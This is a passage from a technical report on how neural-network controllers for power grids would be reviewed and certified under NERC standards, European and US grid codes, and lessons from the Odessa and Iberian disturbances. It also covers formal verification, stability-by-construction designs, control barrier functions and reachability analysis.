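Under the second test, the grid must still meet the TPL-001 requirements for the event in question if a component of the scheme fails when the scheme is needed. NERC's notes list typical components, such as relays, communication channels, power supplies and "logic processing devices" that make decisions from their inputs. By that list, the component is the computer that runs the neural network, not the network's individual weights. The coordinator makes the final decision on what counts as a component.

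A second computer with the same network would therefore satisfy the test for hardware, but both computers would make the same bad decision. Two-out-of-three voting, which Henneberg and Erwin mention as a safeguard against mistaken operation, has a similar weakness. If three separately trained networks were each wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong in about 0.03 per cent of cases. If all three had learned from the same faulty simulator, the figure could be close to 1 per cent.

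Treating the whole policy as one component that might fail would be safer. NERC accepts alternative automatic actions as a backup, so the owner could add a conventional relay that disconnects more blocks in a fixed order if the third line is still overloaded after a few seconds. The relay would compensate when the policy disconnects too few blocks, and the check of all 1,024 combinations covers the cases where the policy disconnects too many. If the relay acts soon enough and can relieve the overload within the six-block limit, a coordinator could approve the policy and relay together without relying on the policy to act correctly.

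A backup also matters because planning studies may not account for a scheme's failure. NERC and a group of system operators told FERC that these studies assume remedial action schemes operate correctly. The group and a committee representing the New England states asked FERC to confirm this, but FERC declined to interpret TPL-001 in that proceeding. If NERC's reading is right, a study cannot represent a controller that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so planners must either assume it always works or leave it out.

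### Checks after the scheme enters service

The five-yearly evaluation checks whether the scheme still corrects the conditions its owner built it for, and whether it interferes with other schemes. Texas RE (2025), the regional entity for most of Texas, gave 1 January 2026 as the date for the first round. In five years, demand could move well away from the patterns a learned policy was trained on. Planners may act sooner if the grid changes materially, but PRC-012-2 sets no threshold that requires them to.

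Approval does not expire. The Midcontinent system operator, MISO, proposed that owners renew it every five years, but FERC saw no reliability reason to add this to the evaluation.

After each operation, the owner has 120 days to determine whether conditions justified it, whether the scheme "responded as designed", whether it solved the problem and whether it had unintended effects. For a neural network, checking that the scheme "responded as designed" can become meaningless. An engineer could feed the recorded measurements into a stored copy of the policy and get the same output, which would show only that the computer worked. The owner needs to define the design by the result it should achieve, such as "flow below 100 MW within five seconds, with at most one block more than necessary".

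This duty would be unmanageable for a controller that acted all the time. If every five-minute adjustment counted as an operation, the owner would have to complete more than 100,000 analyses a year. The fixed trigger avoids this by limiting the policy to rare events.

Correcting a bad decision could take about 14 months, plus any time for retraining. The owner may use 120 days for the analysis and six months for the corrective action plan, and the coordinator may use four months to review a modified scheme. In the meantime, the coordinator or the transmission operator may restrict how the grid runs, for example by lowering the flow on the three lines.

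The functional test shows whether signals arrive, the logic processes them and the right action follows in time. Owners may test a scheme in segments, and a correct operation during a real event counts as a test of the segments involved. NERC's notes describe tests with "known System states and expected results", but there are 252 ways to disconnect exactly 100 MW using ten blocks, so the expected result would have to be a range of acceptable actions. A handful of such tests every six years can reveal a broken connection, but very little about how the policy behaves in untested states.

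### The limited-impact class

A coordinator may classify a scheme as "limited impact" if the scheme cannot cause or contribute to a cascade, instability or similar trouble on the bulk grid, either by operating mistakenly or by failing to operate. PRC-012-2 exempts such schemes from the two single-component tests and allows twelve years between functional tests.

NERC's examples include centrally controlled load shedding that protects a contained area from voltage collapse, which is close to the hypothetical controller. The city is a borderline case, though. If the controller failed and the third line disconnected, the city could lose all 300 MW of its load. An older western class that NERC treats as equivalent excluded schemes whose failure could cause the loss of 300 MW or more. NERC's own criterion has no megawatt figure, and two commenters asked for a glossary definition. FERC decided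 against requiring one because the schemes are so diverse and only this standard uses the term. That leaves the coordinator considerable discretion. Owners in the Northeast also have regional criteria to consider, and IESO's *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025) records that members approved revised criteria in October 2025.

A town that uses 60 MW would be an easier case. The owner could show that the grid tolerates both a blackout of the town and a needless disconnection, and neither result would depend on how often the policy is wrong. But if twenty towns installed copies and every copy responded wrongly to the same regional voltage dip, the grid would lose 1,200 MW of demand at once. Henneberg and Erwin explain that the drafters included the word "contribute" because a scheme may be only one of several causes of an event. A coordinator could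 therefore refuse the classification because each copy could contribute to such a loss.

FERC made clear in Order No. 837 that schemes classified as having limited impact must still meet the TPL-001 planning standard, including its 75 MW cap on disconnecting customers after certain failures. If planners cannot comply without the controller, it has to work in the cases the standard covers.

A learned controller is more likely to be approved if the grid can meet its reliability requirements without it. Because TPL-001 does not require the grid to withstand extreme events, a scheme for those events needs no backup for a failed component. It only has to be harmless when it operates by mistake. If it prevented a blackout in 90 per cent of extreme events, the grid would be better off than with no scheme, and the owner could support that figure with statistics. The coordinator would still have to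 accept 90 per cent as a suitable objective.

### Why retraining triggers a new review

The owner must repeat the review before putting a "functionally modified" scheme into service. The term covers changes to the conditions the scheme monitors, its actions, its level of redundancy, its hardware beyond like-for-like replacement, and its logic "beyond correcting existing errors". Changing only a trigger level is not a functional modification, so in NERC's example an owner can lower an arming level from 500 to 450 MW without a new review. Replacing an old relay with a modern one that performs the same functions is also exempt, unless the owner uses the new relay to add logic.

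Changing the setting from 500 MW to 450 MW has a predictable effect, because the scheme arms 50 MW earlier and otherwise behaves as before. Nobody can see in advance which of a network's responses retraining will change, so weights are not comparable to that setting, although a developer might argue that they are settings and that only the layout of the network is logic. For the same reason, a developer could not easily describe retraining after a bad decision as "correcting existing errors", since it may change many responses that were right.

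Reviewers normally examine only the modified part of a scheme, but they would have to review the whole of a retrained policy again. If the owner retrained the policy every month and each review took four months, four versions would be awaiting approval at any time. A policy that kept learning in service could not comply, because each update would need approval first. The owner and the coordinator could agree on a faster schedule for versions that pass a fixed set of simulations. The owner can also keep the trigger outside the neural network, so that changing the trigger level needs no review.

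The owner has to submit the scheme only when the scheme itself changes, so distribution shift does not trigger a submission. If the grid changed and the controller did not, any resulting problem might go unnoticed until the next five-yearly evaluation.

### Configuration changes under CIP-010

Retraining may also fall under CIP-010, NERC's cyber security standard on configuration changes, which applies to computer systems with a high or medium impact on the bulk grid. The current version, CIP-010-4, requires the owner to keep a baseline record of each system's network ports, security patches and software, including custom software. A new file of weights probably counts as a change to custom software, so the owner would have to authorise and document it, verify that it had not weakened the required security controls, and update the record within 30 days. For high-impact systems, the owner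 must generally test the change first.

The owner does all this without an outside reviewer, and the tests cover areas such as passwords, network access and protection from malicious code. A retrained controller could pass them all and still disconnect the wrong customers.

The next version of the standard, CIP-010-5, will probably apply to fewer retrained policies. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved this version, which drops the baseline partly because software no longer stays on one server. The final draft, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), requires authorisation only for changes that alter the behaviour of security controls, and gives software updates as an example of changes that may do so. Owners must still verify the source and integrity of software before installing it, where the supplier provides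 a way to do so, which would help protect against tampered weights.

CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory in 2028, but owners may adopt it early if they notify their regional entity. *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) gives the order's effective date as 26 May 2026, and the first early adoption date was six months later, in late November. Under the new version, a retrained policy might need no authorisation under CIP-010 if it left the security controls unchanged. The owner would still have to submit it for review under PRC-012-2 if the controller was a remedial action scheme.

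## Grid-code certification of plants and inverters

The review of remedial action schemes does not cover governors, inverters and most other controls inside a plant. The owner of such a device must use tests and simulations to show that the plant meets the grid code. Most codes describe how a plant must respond and let the manufacturer choose the method. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2024) for its standard on inverters says that requiring plants to stay connected through defined disturbances is simpler than restricting "the myriad of control approaches, protections, and settings". A neural network is therefore as eligible as any other controller, but its owner must produce evidence through a process that assumes devices are identical and their behaviour is fixed.

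### From one inverter on a test bench to a working plant

Suppose a developer wants to connect a 100 MW solar and battery plant with 50 identical 2 MW inverters. IEEE 2800.2, a recommended practice for inverter-based plants on transmission grids, describes a chain of evidence. ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers, outlined this chain while IEEE 2800.2 was in draft. For this plant, it would run roughly as follows.

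1. A laboratory connects one inverter to a supply that imitates the grid and records its response to voltage dips and other disturbances. This is the type test.
2. The manufacturer simulates the same disturbances and compares the results with the measurements, which validates the model of one inverter.
3. Engineers combine 50 copies of that model with models of the cables, transformers and plant controller. They then simulate disturbances at the point where the plant meets the grid.
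4. After construction, an inspector checks that the installed equipment and settings match the design.
5. Commissioning staff test the finished plant, for instance by changing its voltage target, and use the measurements to validate the plant model.
6. Recorders capture the plant's response to real disturbances, and the owner repeats some tests periodically.

System operators rarely agree to short-circuit a transmission line for a test, so almost all evidence about how the whole plant handles a severe fault comes from step 3.

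### The codes and their status in 2026

The European Union's code for generators, Regulation 2016/631 (RfG), sorts plants into types A to D by size and connection voltage, with stricter duties for the larger types. Owners may use equipment certificates from an authorised certifier as part of their evidence of compliance. For the largest plants, the system operator first gives permission to energise the site, then to run for a limited period, and finally to operate permanently once the tests and simulations are complete.

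A revision, RfG 2.0, is late. VDE FNN's *Reinstate established deadlines for the national implementation of the NC RfG 2.0* (2026) says that the draft largely follows ACER's December 2023 proposal and that the Commission consulted on the draft from 8 July to 25 August 2026. Giner Folqués of ENTSO-E, in *Wind & Solar Track* (2026), expected RfG 2.0 to enter into force at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The draft adds requirements for grid-forming plants, which set their own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's.

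Germany implements RfG through VDE's technical connection rules, such as VDE-AR-N 4110 for medium voltage, and relies heavily on independent certifiers. An accredited body issues a unit certificate for each model of inverter or turbine after reviewing its type tests and validated simulation model. For larger plants, a certifier then assesses the complete design and issues a plant certificate. Once the plant is built, an expert compares it with the certificate and issues a declaration of conformity. A manufacturer with a learned controller would need to convince the body that issues the unit certificate, and every later step would rely on that body's judgement.

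In the United States, IEEE 1547 is the standard for distribution networks. Its companion, 1547.1, specifies type, production, commissioning and periodic tests, according to IEEE's *Standard Conformance Test Procedures for Equipment Interconnecting Distributed Energy Resources* (2026). IEEE authorised a revision of 1547.1 in June 2026 and was already revising 1547. For plants on transmission grids, IEEE (2026) published 2800.2 on 30 June 2026 and has begun to revise the underlying standard, IEEE 2800-2022. According to EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, FERC and NERC saw potential value in the two documents but declined to incorporate them.

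NERC wrote its own mandatory standard, PRC-029-1, which borrows some of IEEE 2800's terms and criteria. IEEE PES's *Inverter-Based Resources Standards in Electric Power Grids* (2026) gives its start dates as 1 October 2026 for plants above 75 MVA connected at 100 kV or higher, and 1 January 2027 for those above 20 MVA at 60 kV or higher. Because some owners could not find enough qualified manufacturers and vendors to finish the design work in time, NERC has told its enforcement staff how to use discretion over the design requirements, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026). A successor, PRC-029-2, won 90.75 per cent approval in an industry ballot, and Texas RE (2026) listed 28 August 2026 as the deadline for filing it with FERC.

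The matching standard for simulation models is MOD-026-2. FERC approved it in February 2026, along with new versions of the data and system-model standards, MOD-032-2 and MOD-033-3.

### A voltage dip from start to finish

When a short circuit occurs on the grid, the voltage nearby falls until protective relays isolate the fault. If plants disconnect during the dip, the grid loses generation as well as the faulty line. Grid codes therefore contain a curve that shows how long a plant must stay connected at each voltage. For solar plants and batteries, NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* sets these minimum times:

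| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| 90 to 105 per cent | No time limit |
| 70 to 90 per cent | 6 seconds |
| 50 to 70 per cent | 3 seconds |
| 25 to 50 per cent | 1.2 seconds |
| Below 25 per cent | 0.32 seconds |

Suppose the 100 MW plant is producing 80 MW when a nearby fault cuts the voltage to 40 per cent for 0.15 seconds. The voltage then recovers to 80 per cent for two seconds and finally to 96 per cent. The periods at 40 and 80 per cent are both shorter than the minimum times in the table, so the plant must stay connected throughout.

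The plant must also support the voltage during the dip. If its inverters can carry 110 per cent of their rated current, then at 40 per cent voltage they can deliver at most 0.4 × 1.1 × 100 = 44 MVA. Reactive power has priority by default. If the plant supplies 40 Mvar, it can still produce about 18 MW, and NERC accepts the temporary loss of the other 62 MW.

The voltage passes 90 per cent after 2.15 seconds, and the plant then has one second, until 3.15 seconds, to return to 80 MW or to whatever the sunlight allows if that is less. The plant fails if it has reached only 70 MW by then under a clear sky. It also fails if it disconnects at any point, even briefly, or if its own response pushes the voltage too high during the recovery.

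The times in the table accumulate over any ten seconds, so a plant that has been through two half-second dips to 45 per cent has to ride through only another 0.2 seconds at that level. A learned controller that receives only the present voltage cannot track this accumulated time. NERC also prohibits instantaneous tripping on voltage measurements filtered over less than one cycle, or 16.6 milliseconds. If a learned controller reads raw samples and can disconnect the plant, its designer has to prevent a single odd sample from causing a trip. The curve applies at the high-voltage side of the plant's main transformer, but each inverter normally measures the voltage at its own terminals.

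NERC does not specify a number of test points. It lists simulations, studies and reviews of settings as acceptable evidence of a compliant design, and owners must also keep recordings of real disturbances. Equipment standards can be more specific. The 2008 edition of IEC 61400-21, the international test standard for wind turbines, lists voltage dips to about 90, 50 and 20 per cent of normal, each tested on all three phases and on only two. The laboratory runs every dip at both low and high output, for 12 cases in total.

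### What twelve dips show about a neural network

A conventional inverter might supply extra reactive current in proportion to the fall in voltage, up to a limit. With a gain of two, it supplies an extra 20 per cent of rated current at 90 per cent voltage and 100 per cent at half voltage. An engineer who knows that the response is a straight line with a cap can check the slope with a couple of tests, and has good reason to expect the right current at 70 per cent voltage without testing that point.

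Tests at the same voltages show much less about a neural network. Many networks consist of units that calculate r(x) = max(0, x), which is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input otherwise. Three such units can produce

f(v) = 20 × [r(v − 0.30) − 2r(v − 0.35) + r(v − 0.40)],

where v is the voltage as a share of normal. This function is zero at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the three voltages in the wind-turbine test, but rises to one at 0.35. If the inverter disconnects whenever f exceeds 0.5, it will pass all 12 cases and then trip in any dip to between 32.5 and 37.5 per cent. Repeating the tests would not reveal the fault.

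Training is unlikely to produce exactly this function, but it can produce errors between the test points, especially if the developer trains the policy on the published test cases. A designer can remove the danger in this example by preventing the policy from disconnecting the inverter, but the policy could still supply the wrong current.

Simulation allows a much denser set of tests. Combining 18 voltages, five durations, five output levels, four kinds of fault and three grid strengths gives 5,400 cases, which one computer can finish in under four days if each takes a minute. Testing voltages in steps of five percentage points would include 35 per cent and catch the controller fault above, but it would miss one confined to 36 to 39 per cent. Only a mathematical proof about the neural network can rule out all faults between the tested points.

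NERC relies on real disturbances to find what the design evidence misses. Its rationale describes PRC-029 as "event-based", and a plant becomes non-compliant when an event shows that it did not meet a requirement. Rare failures can take a long time to appear. If a plant experiences 20 voltage dips a year and its policy mishandles 1 per cent of them, the first failure will come after about five years on average. If 100 plants use the same policy, the first failure among them may come much sooner.

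### The model that the owner would submit

MOD-026-2 distinguishes between verifying and validating a simulation model. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) defines verification as confirming, from design and settings documents, that the model's structure and parameters represent the equipment. Validation compares simulation results with measurements. For a learned controller, verification could be as simple as confirming that the model contains the same weights file as the inverter. This is easier than checking hundreds of settings by hand, but it does not show the planner how the controller behaves.

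Owners must provide two kinds of model. A positive-sequence model treats the three phases as one balanced phase and runs in steps of a few milliseconds, so it is fast enough for studies of a whole region. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model represents each phase separately in steps of microseconds, so it can show the fast controls inside an inverter.

The owner of a learned controller could choose a generic model from the standard library and adjust its parameters until it roughly matches the device. But those models assume conventional control loops, and a good match in the tested cases would be little evidence of a match in others. A user-defined model that contains the trained network itself is more faithful. It is usually a compiled file that planners can run but cannot read. This works well in an EMT study. In a positive-sequence study with steps of four milliseconds, a policy designed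 to read measurements every 0.1 milliseconds would receive only one for every 40 it was designed to receive. The developer would have to build a simplified substitute and show how much it differs from the original.

Compiled files also make owners dependent on their suppliers. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) reports that Texas plant owners had until 1 June 2026 to submit models for a new version of the planning software, but some could not do so until manufacturers released compatible files. The new software caused this delay even though the inverters had not changed. If a manufacturer retrained a policy every month, planners would need a new file each time.

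MOD-026-2 excuses older plants from supplying an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports the model. Six US grid operators, worried about such cases, asked FERC to remove this exclusion. FERC refused because owners would then have to build models through costly stress tests that might endanger the grid. The exclusion covers only plants that began commercial operation before the standard takes effect. A later plant with a learned controller would still owe a model if the controller's developer went out of business, so the plant's owner would be wise to secure a copy of the weights and the code that runs them.

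After a disturbance, planners can replay the recorded event in their model and compare the results. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025) explains that the plant owner must address deficiencies that planners find in its model. With an exact copy of the network, the simulated results could match the recording very closely. A close match would show that the model is accurate, which is useful even if the behaviour it reproduces is bad.

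### Software updates and continued learning

Under the EU code, an owner must notify the system operator before making a change that may affect the plant's compliance. The operator may then request new tests and simulations. German unit certificates identify the software version and usually last five years, so the manufacturer has to ask the certifier whether an update affects the plant's electrical behaviour. A new web interface clearly does not, but new weights in the current controller almost certainly do, even if the developer retrained the network to correct only one response.

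A large enough change can bring an older plant under newer rules. This is a sensitive subject in the current revision. In its *Review of the Network Code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), BDEW, the German energy industry association, asked the Commission to limit how far RfG 2.0 applies to existing plants. An owner replacing a conventional controller with a learned one would want to know in advance whether the replacement would bring the plant under the newer rules.

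The American standard PRC-029 allows exemptions for plants that were already in service when it took effect, but the owner must show that hardware prevents the plant from complying and that no software update or settings change can fix the problem. A plant that fails because of its controller's learned weights would therefore not qualify.

Continued learning is harder to certify than occasional updates. Suppose each of the 50 inverters adjusts its policy to its own measurements. After a month the plant contains 50 different policies, and none of them is the one that was type-tested. The plant model is also wrong, because it assumes 50 copies of the tested unit. The developer could avoid this by freezing the weights in service and training a separate copy on the recorded data. The laboratory and the planners can then repeat their tests on the new version before anyone installs it.

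Another option is to certify a device for a range of gains. Many conventional controllers have adjustable gains, and engineers can test a device at several settings between the permitted minimum and maximum. A learned program could then choose the gain within that range, while a conventional control loop handled the rest of the control. The tests would have to include changes of gain during a disturbance, because a system can be stable at each of two gains but unstable when a program switches rapidly between them.

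### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

Two events near Odessa, Texas, showed that approved plants can behave very differently from what was expected. On 9 May 2021 a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant and caused a short circuit. NERC and Texas RE reported in *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) that the gas plant lost 192 MW. Solar plants, some about 200 miles away, cut their output by another 1,112 MW, and wind plants by 36 MW. The fault had not disconnected any of these solar plants from the grid.

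The largest cause, at 389 MW, was a loss of synchronism in the phase-locked loop, the part of an inverter's control that tracks the timing of the grid's voltage wave. Inverters that disconnected on very brief overvoltages accounted for 269 MW. Another 153 MW came from momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current. The investigators noted that positive-sequence models cannot reproduce the first two causes. Planners who used only those models could not have predicted the resulting loss of 658 MW, or 59 per cent of the solar loss.

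A similar fault 13 months later, on 4 June 2022, caused a larger loss of generation. The second report, *2022 Odessa Disturbance*, put it at 2,555 MW, including 1,711 MW of solar. Overcurrent protection inside inverters accounted for 459 MW. Another 385 MW was lost because of a function that disconnects an inverter when the voltage phase shifts suddenly, although it is meant to detect small local networks that have separated from the main grid. Several plants from the 2021 event were involved again.

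At the time, the relevant NERC standard mainly governed voltage and frequency protection settings. According to NERC's rationale for PRC-029, plants often failed because of controls and protection only indirectly related to voltage and frequency. The new standard therefore covers the entire plant's performance and specifically forbids trips caused by the phase-locked loop losing synchronism.

A learned controller that replaced only one part of an inverter would have the same problem. Even if its policy chose the right current in every voltage dip, the overcurrent protection could still disconnect the device, so developers have to test the policy together with the surrounding hardware and protection. Shared software is also a danger in both cases, because plants far apart can respond to one fault in the same wrong way.

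The Odessa investigators could trace most of the lost megawatts to named functions, and engineers could often fix the problem by disabling a function or changing its threshold. A neural network has no single setting to change, so the manufacturer would have to retrain it and repeat the tests. But the manufacturer could then send one corrected policy to every plant, whereas the Odessa owners needed different remedies for different devices.

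### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was much larger. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, the whole load of both countries. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

ENTSO-E (2026) published a 49-member expert panel's final report on the Iberian blackout on 20 March 2026. The panel found several interacting causes, including oscillations, weaknesses in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output, and disconnections of generators in Spain. The main problem, in the panel's words, was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism,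 although some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia. Inertia is the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency.

Many smaller renewable plants were operating at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power was a set proportion of their output, whatever the voltage. A plant producing 100 MW at a power factor of 0.98 may absorb about 20 Mvar, which helps hold the voltage down. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10 Mvar, and the voltage rises. When the voltage is already high, this can push it past other plants' limits. Those plants then disconnect and stop absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage further.

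According to Particle.news' *ENTSO‑E Final Report on Iberian Blackout Issues 22 Fixes*, one early loss, of about 335 MW near Granada, came from a trip below the legal voltage threshold. Better checks on protection settings could have caught that error. But a plant that kept to a fixed power factor could comply fully with its instructions and still make the overvoltage worse. More thorough certification of the controller would not have helped, because the requirement was inadequate. Likewise, a learned controller would not be trained to support the voltage if its reward counted only energy sales and damage to its own equipment.

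The blackout exposes a gap in tests that examine one plant at a time. It is not evidence that learned controllers are more dangerous than conventional ones, since the causes the panel identified did not include machine learning. For example, ten plants might each use a policy trained to remove the whole voltage error in a simulator with no other plants. If the voltage were 2 kV too high, together they would lower it by about 20 kV, then all try to raise it again. Engineers prevent this in conventional plants with a droop setting, which limits how much reactive power each plant supplies for a given voltage error, and they can use the settings to calculate the combined response. A neural network has no such setting unless the designer adds one, so planners would have to simulate the ten plants together.

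## Proofs and runtime shields

To rule out faults like the one that testing with twelve voltage dips missed, engineers can prove properties of a controller before it enters service. They can also add a runtime shield, which checks each action before the controller carries it out.

### Bounding a neural network's output

Neural-network verification needs a trained network, a range for each input and a limit on the output. A program then tries to prove that no input within the ranges can push the output past the limit.

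The faulty inverter in the previous section disconnected whenever

f(v) = 20 × [r(v − 0.30) − 2r(v − 0.35) + r(v − 0.40)]

exceeded 0.5. Suppose a verifier has to check every voltage from 0 to 0.9. If it bounds each of the three units separately, it finds only that f cannot exceed 22. That bound is useless, because it combines the highest values of the first and third units with a zero from the second, and no single voltage produces all three. So the program splits the range. Below 0.30 every unit gives zero, and above 0.40 the three terms cancel, so f is zero in both parts. Between them, the program tries 0.35, finds that f equals 1, and returns that voltage as a counterexample. Once the manufacturer has corrected the network, the same procedure can prove that no voltage in the range triggers a trip.

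*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading program of this kind. The program encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the inputs, which are easy to minimise and maximise, and splits the input range wherever the enclosure is too loose. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once. The program returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the program ran out of time, and the network may still be safe.

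*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced such proofs to power systems, for neural networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe, on test grids of up to 162 nodes. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) found that the proved worst case could be ten times as bad as the worst case found by sampling. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reports a speed-up of more than 100 times over a commercial optimisation program.

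The most complete results come from Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. They trained neural networks to imitate a program that finds the cheapest way to run a grid, then tried to prove limits on the networks' results for every combination of loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. The networks learned from solved examples, but the same proof method applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

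On a grid of 793 nodes, the worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases was 1 per cent of normal voltage. The tightest bound the verifier could prove in 300 seconds was 5,300 per cent, which is physically absurd. Giraud and colleagues then trained a second network with a penalty on its provable worst case. The bound fell to 35 per cent, but the worst tested case rose to 5 per cent. The second network's true worst case is between 5 and 35 per cent, so it breaks its voltage limits wherever in that range the true figure falls.

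Some of the proofs succeeded. They showed that no combination of loads in the range could overload a line on the 57-node grid, and that a neural network of a different design kept every generator's voltage within limits on the 118-node grid. But the only inputs were loads, so the proofs do not cover the loss of a line. Repeating a 300-second search for each of the 268 outages on Manoharan's 300-node grid would take about 22 hours, and an operator would need separate searches for voltages and line flows.

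### Policies that are stable by construction

A controller's output changes the grid, which changes the next measurement and the controller's next response. A bound on one output does not show how this loop behaves. Proofs about the loop often use a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the desired operating state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If V always falls, the system must settle at that state.

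For a single generator, let ω be the deviation from standard frequency and u(ω) the power that the controller removes in response. A simple model is

M dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω),

where M is the inertia and D the natural damping. With V = ½Mω², the rate of change is

dV/dt = −Dω² − ω u(ω).

The first term is negative whenever the frequency differs from its nominal value. The second is never positive if the controller removes power when the frequency is high and adds power when it is low. V therefore falls regardless of the exact shape of u.

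Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, proved a similar result for a whole network. The proof requires each controller's output to increase with the local frequency deviation and to be zero when the deviation is zero. The researchers designed neural networks that can only represent such functions and trained them by reinforcement learning. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) extends the idea to controllers that respond to accumulated frequency error.

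In the design by Cui and colleagues, the controller's structure enforces stability, so retraining cannot remove it. This has a practical advantage for the approval processes described earlier, because a reviewer could in principle examine the structure once. A verifier's result applies to only one set of weights, so the owner has to run the verifier again after retraining. The stability proof also does not depend on a particular network layout, so it can remain valid after a line fails.

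The proof by Cui and colleagues assumes that lines have no losses, every voltage stays at its normal value, and the voltage angles of connected nodes differ by less than 90 degrees. A model with fixed voltages cannot show voltage collapse. They used a more detailed generator model only in their simulations.

Stability also differs from staying within limits. If the frequency falls from 60 to 59 hertz and then recovers, the system is stable, but relays may already have disconnected customers. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve both. An optimisation program calculated responses that kept the frequency of a small diesel and wind grid within limits, and a neural network learned to imitate them under a Lyapunov condition. The condition guarantees stability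 in a linear model with four variables and no disturbance. For the frequency limit, Kamal and colleagues relied on the training examples and on simulations of the full 33-node grid.

Other methods give weaker guarantees. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) adds a training penalty for states in which V does not fall fast enough, but this penalty proves nothing about states that training never reached. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses proofs for small systems and tests for medium-sized ones, where it argues that validity is "almost assured". This is not a deterministic guarantee, though it may be a reasonable engineering judgement.

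### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures the distance to a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative outside. In the simplest case, the controller must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. In words, the system may approach its limit, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and at the limit it may not go any further.

For the three lines, h can be 200 MW minus the total flow. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the flow may rise by up to 5 MW a minute at 150 MW, by 1 MW a minute at 190 MW, and not at all at 200 MW. If a policy's command would raise the flow by 3 MW a minute at 190 MW, a filter changes the command so that the flow rises by only 1 MW a minute. With several limits and several devices, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the policy's.

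Voltages make this harder because they adjust almost at once to satisfy the algebraic equations of power flow, while generator speeds change gradually and follow differential equations. Many earlier methods eliminated the algebraic equations, and the voltages with them, but *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) keeps both. A voltage command passes through several stages of a generator's controls before it takes effect, so the paper's filter has to apply the slowing-down condition to a chain of up to five derivatives.

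They compared runs with and without the filter on a four-generator test system and a 39-node model of the New England grid. The limits were 5 per cent for voltage and 0.5 hertz for frequency. The deviations below are derived from the barrier values they report.

| Test | Largest deviation without filter | Largest deviation with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Four generators, loads rise 5 per cent, voltage control only | 4.3 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
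| Four generators, loads rise 5 per cent, voltage and frequency control | 9.5 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| Four generators, one trips | 0.66 hertz | 0.62 hertz |
| 39 nodes, one generator trips | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| 39 nodes, loads rise 15 per cent | 15.9 per cent | 8.1 per cent |
| 39 nodes, loads rise 20 per cent | Collapse after 2.6 seconds | 9.1 per cent |

The filter helps, and in the last test it prevented a collapse. But three of the six filtered runs still broke a limit, because the filter could adjust the generators' settings only within a narrow range. When no permitted command satisfies the inequality, the filter relaxes it and allows a violation. Albustami and colleagues report some relaxation in five of the six tests, and in the sixth, the 39-node generator trip, the filter never had to act. The theorem guarantees that the system stays within its limits only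 if the filter never relaxes the inequality, so it did not apply in any test where the filter acted.

The nominal controllers in these tests were conventional, though the method also allows a learned policy. On the 39-node system, the filter averaged 15 milliseconds per step in the hardest case, within its 20-millisecond budget, but the slowest step took 87 milliseconds. Preparing the equations took minutes for that system and did not finish in a practical time for a 140-node system.

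### Enclosing every possible trajectory

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states, a set of possible disturbances and a model of the grid with its controller. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach at each moment over a given period. If the region never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

Suppose the flow on the three lines is between 175 and 185 MW and can change by at most 2 MW a minute. After five minutes it must be between 165 and 195 MW, which proves that it stays below 200 MW. After ten minutes the range extends to 205 MW, and the proof fails. The real flow might never get that high because the controller would react, but proving this would require including that reaction in the calculation.

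Albustami and colleagues write that earlier work verified grids of up to 30 nodes, without a safety filter in the loop. When they applied the method to their own system, the program took about eight minutes to certify 2.5 seconds of operation for the 39-node grid, and every generator stayed at least 0.4 hertz inside the frequency limit. For the four-generator system, it certified the voltages for 1.5 seconds of operation.

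In both cases, the disturbance was a 2 per cent rise in load that could differ from the forecast by about 1 per cent. Neither case included a generator trip or a line failure, so neither certificate covers any contingency of the kind the N-1 rule requires.

### Shields that simulate before acting

A runtime shield simulates the proposed action from the current state and replaces it if the result violates the limits. The N-1 sweep described earlier is a strict version of this.

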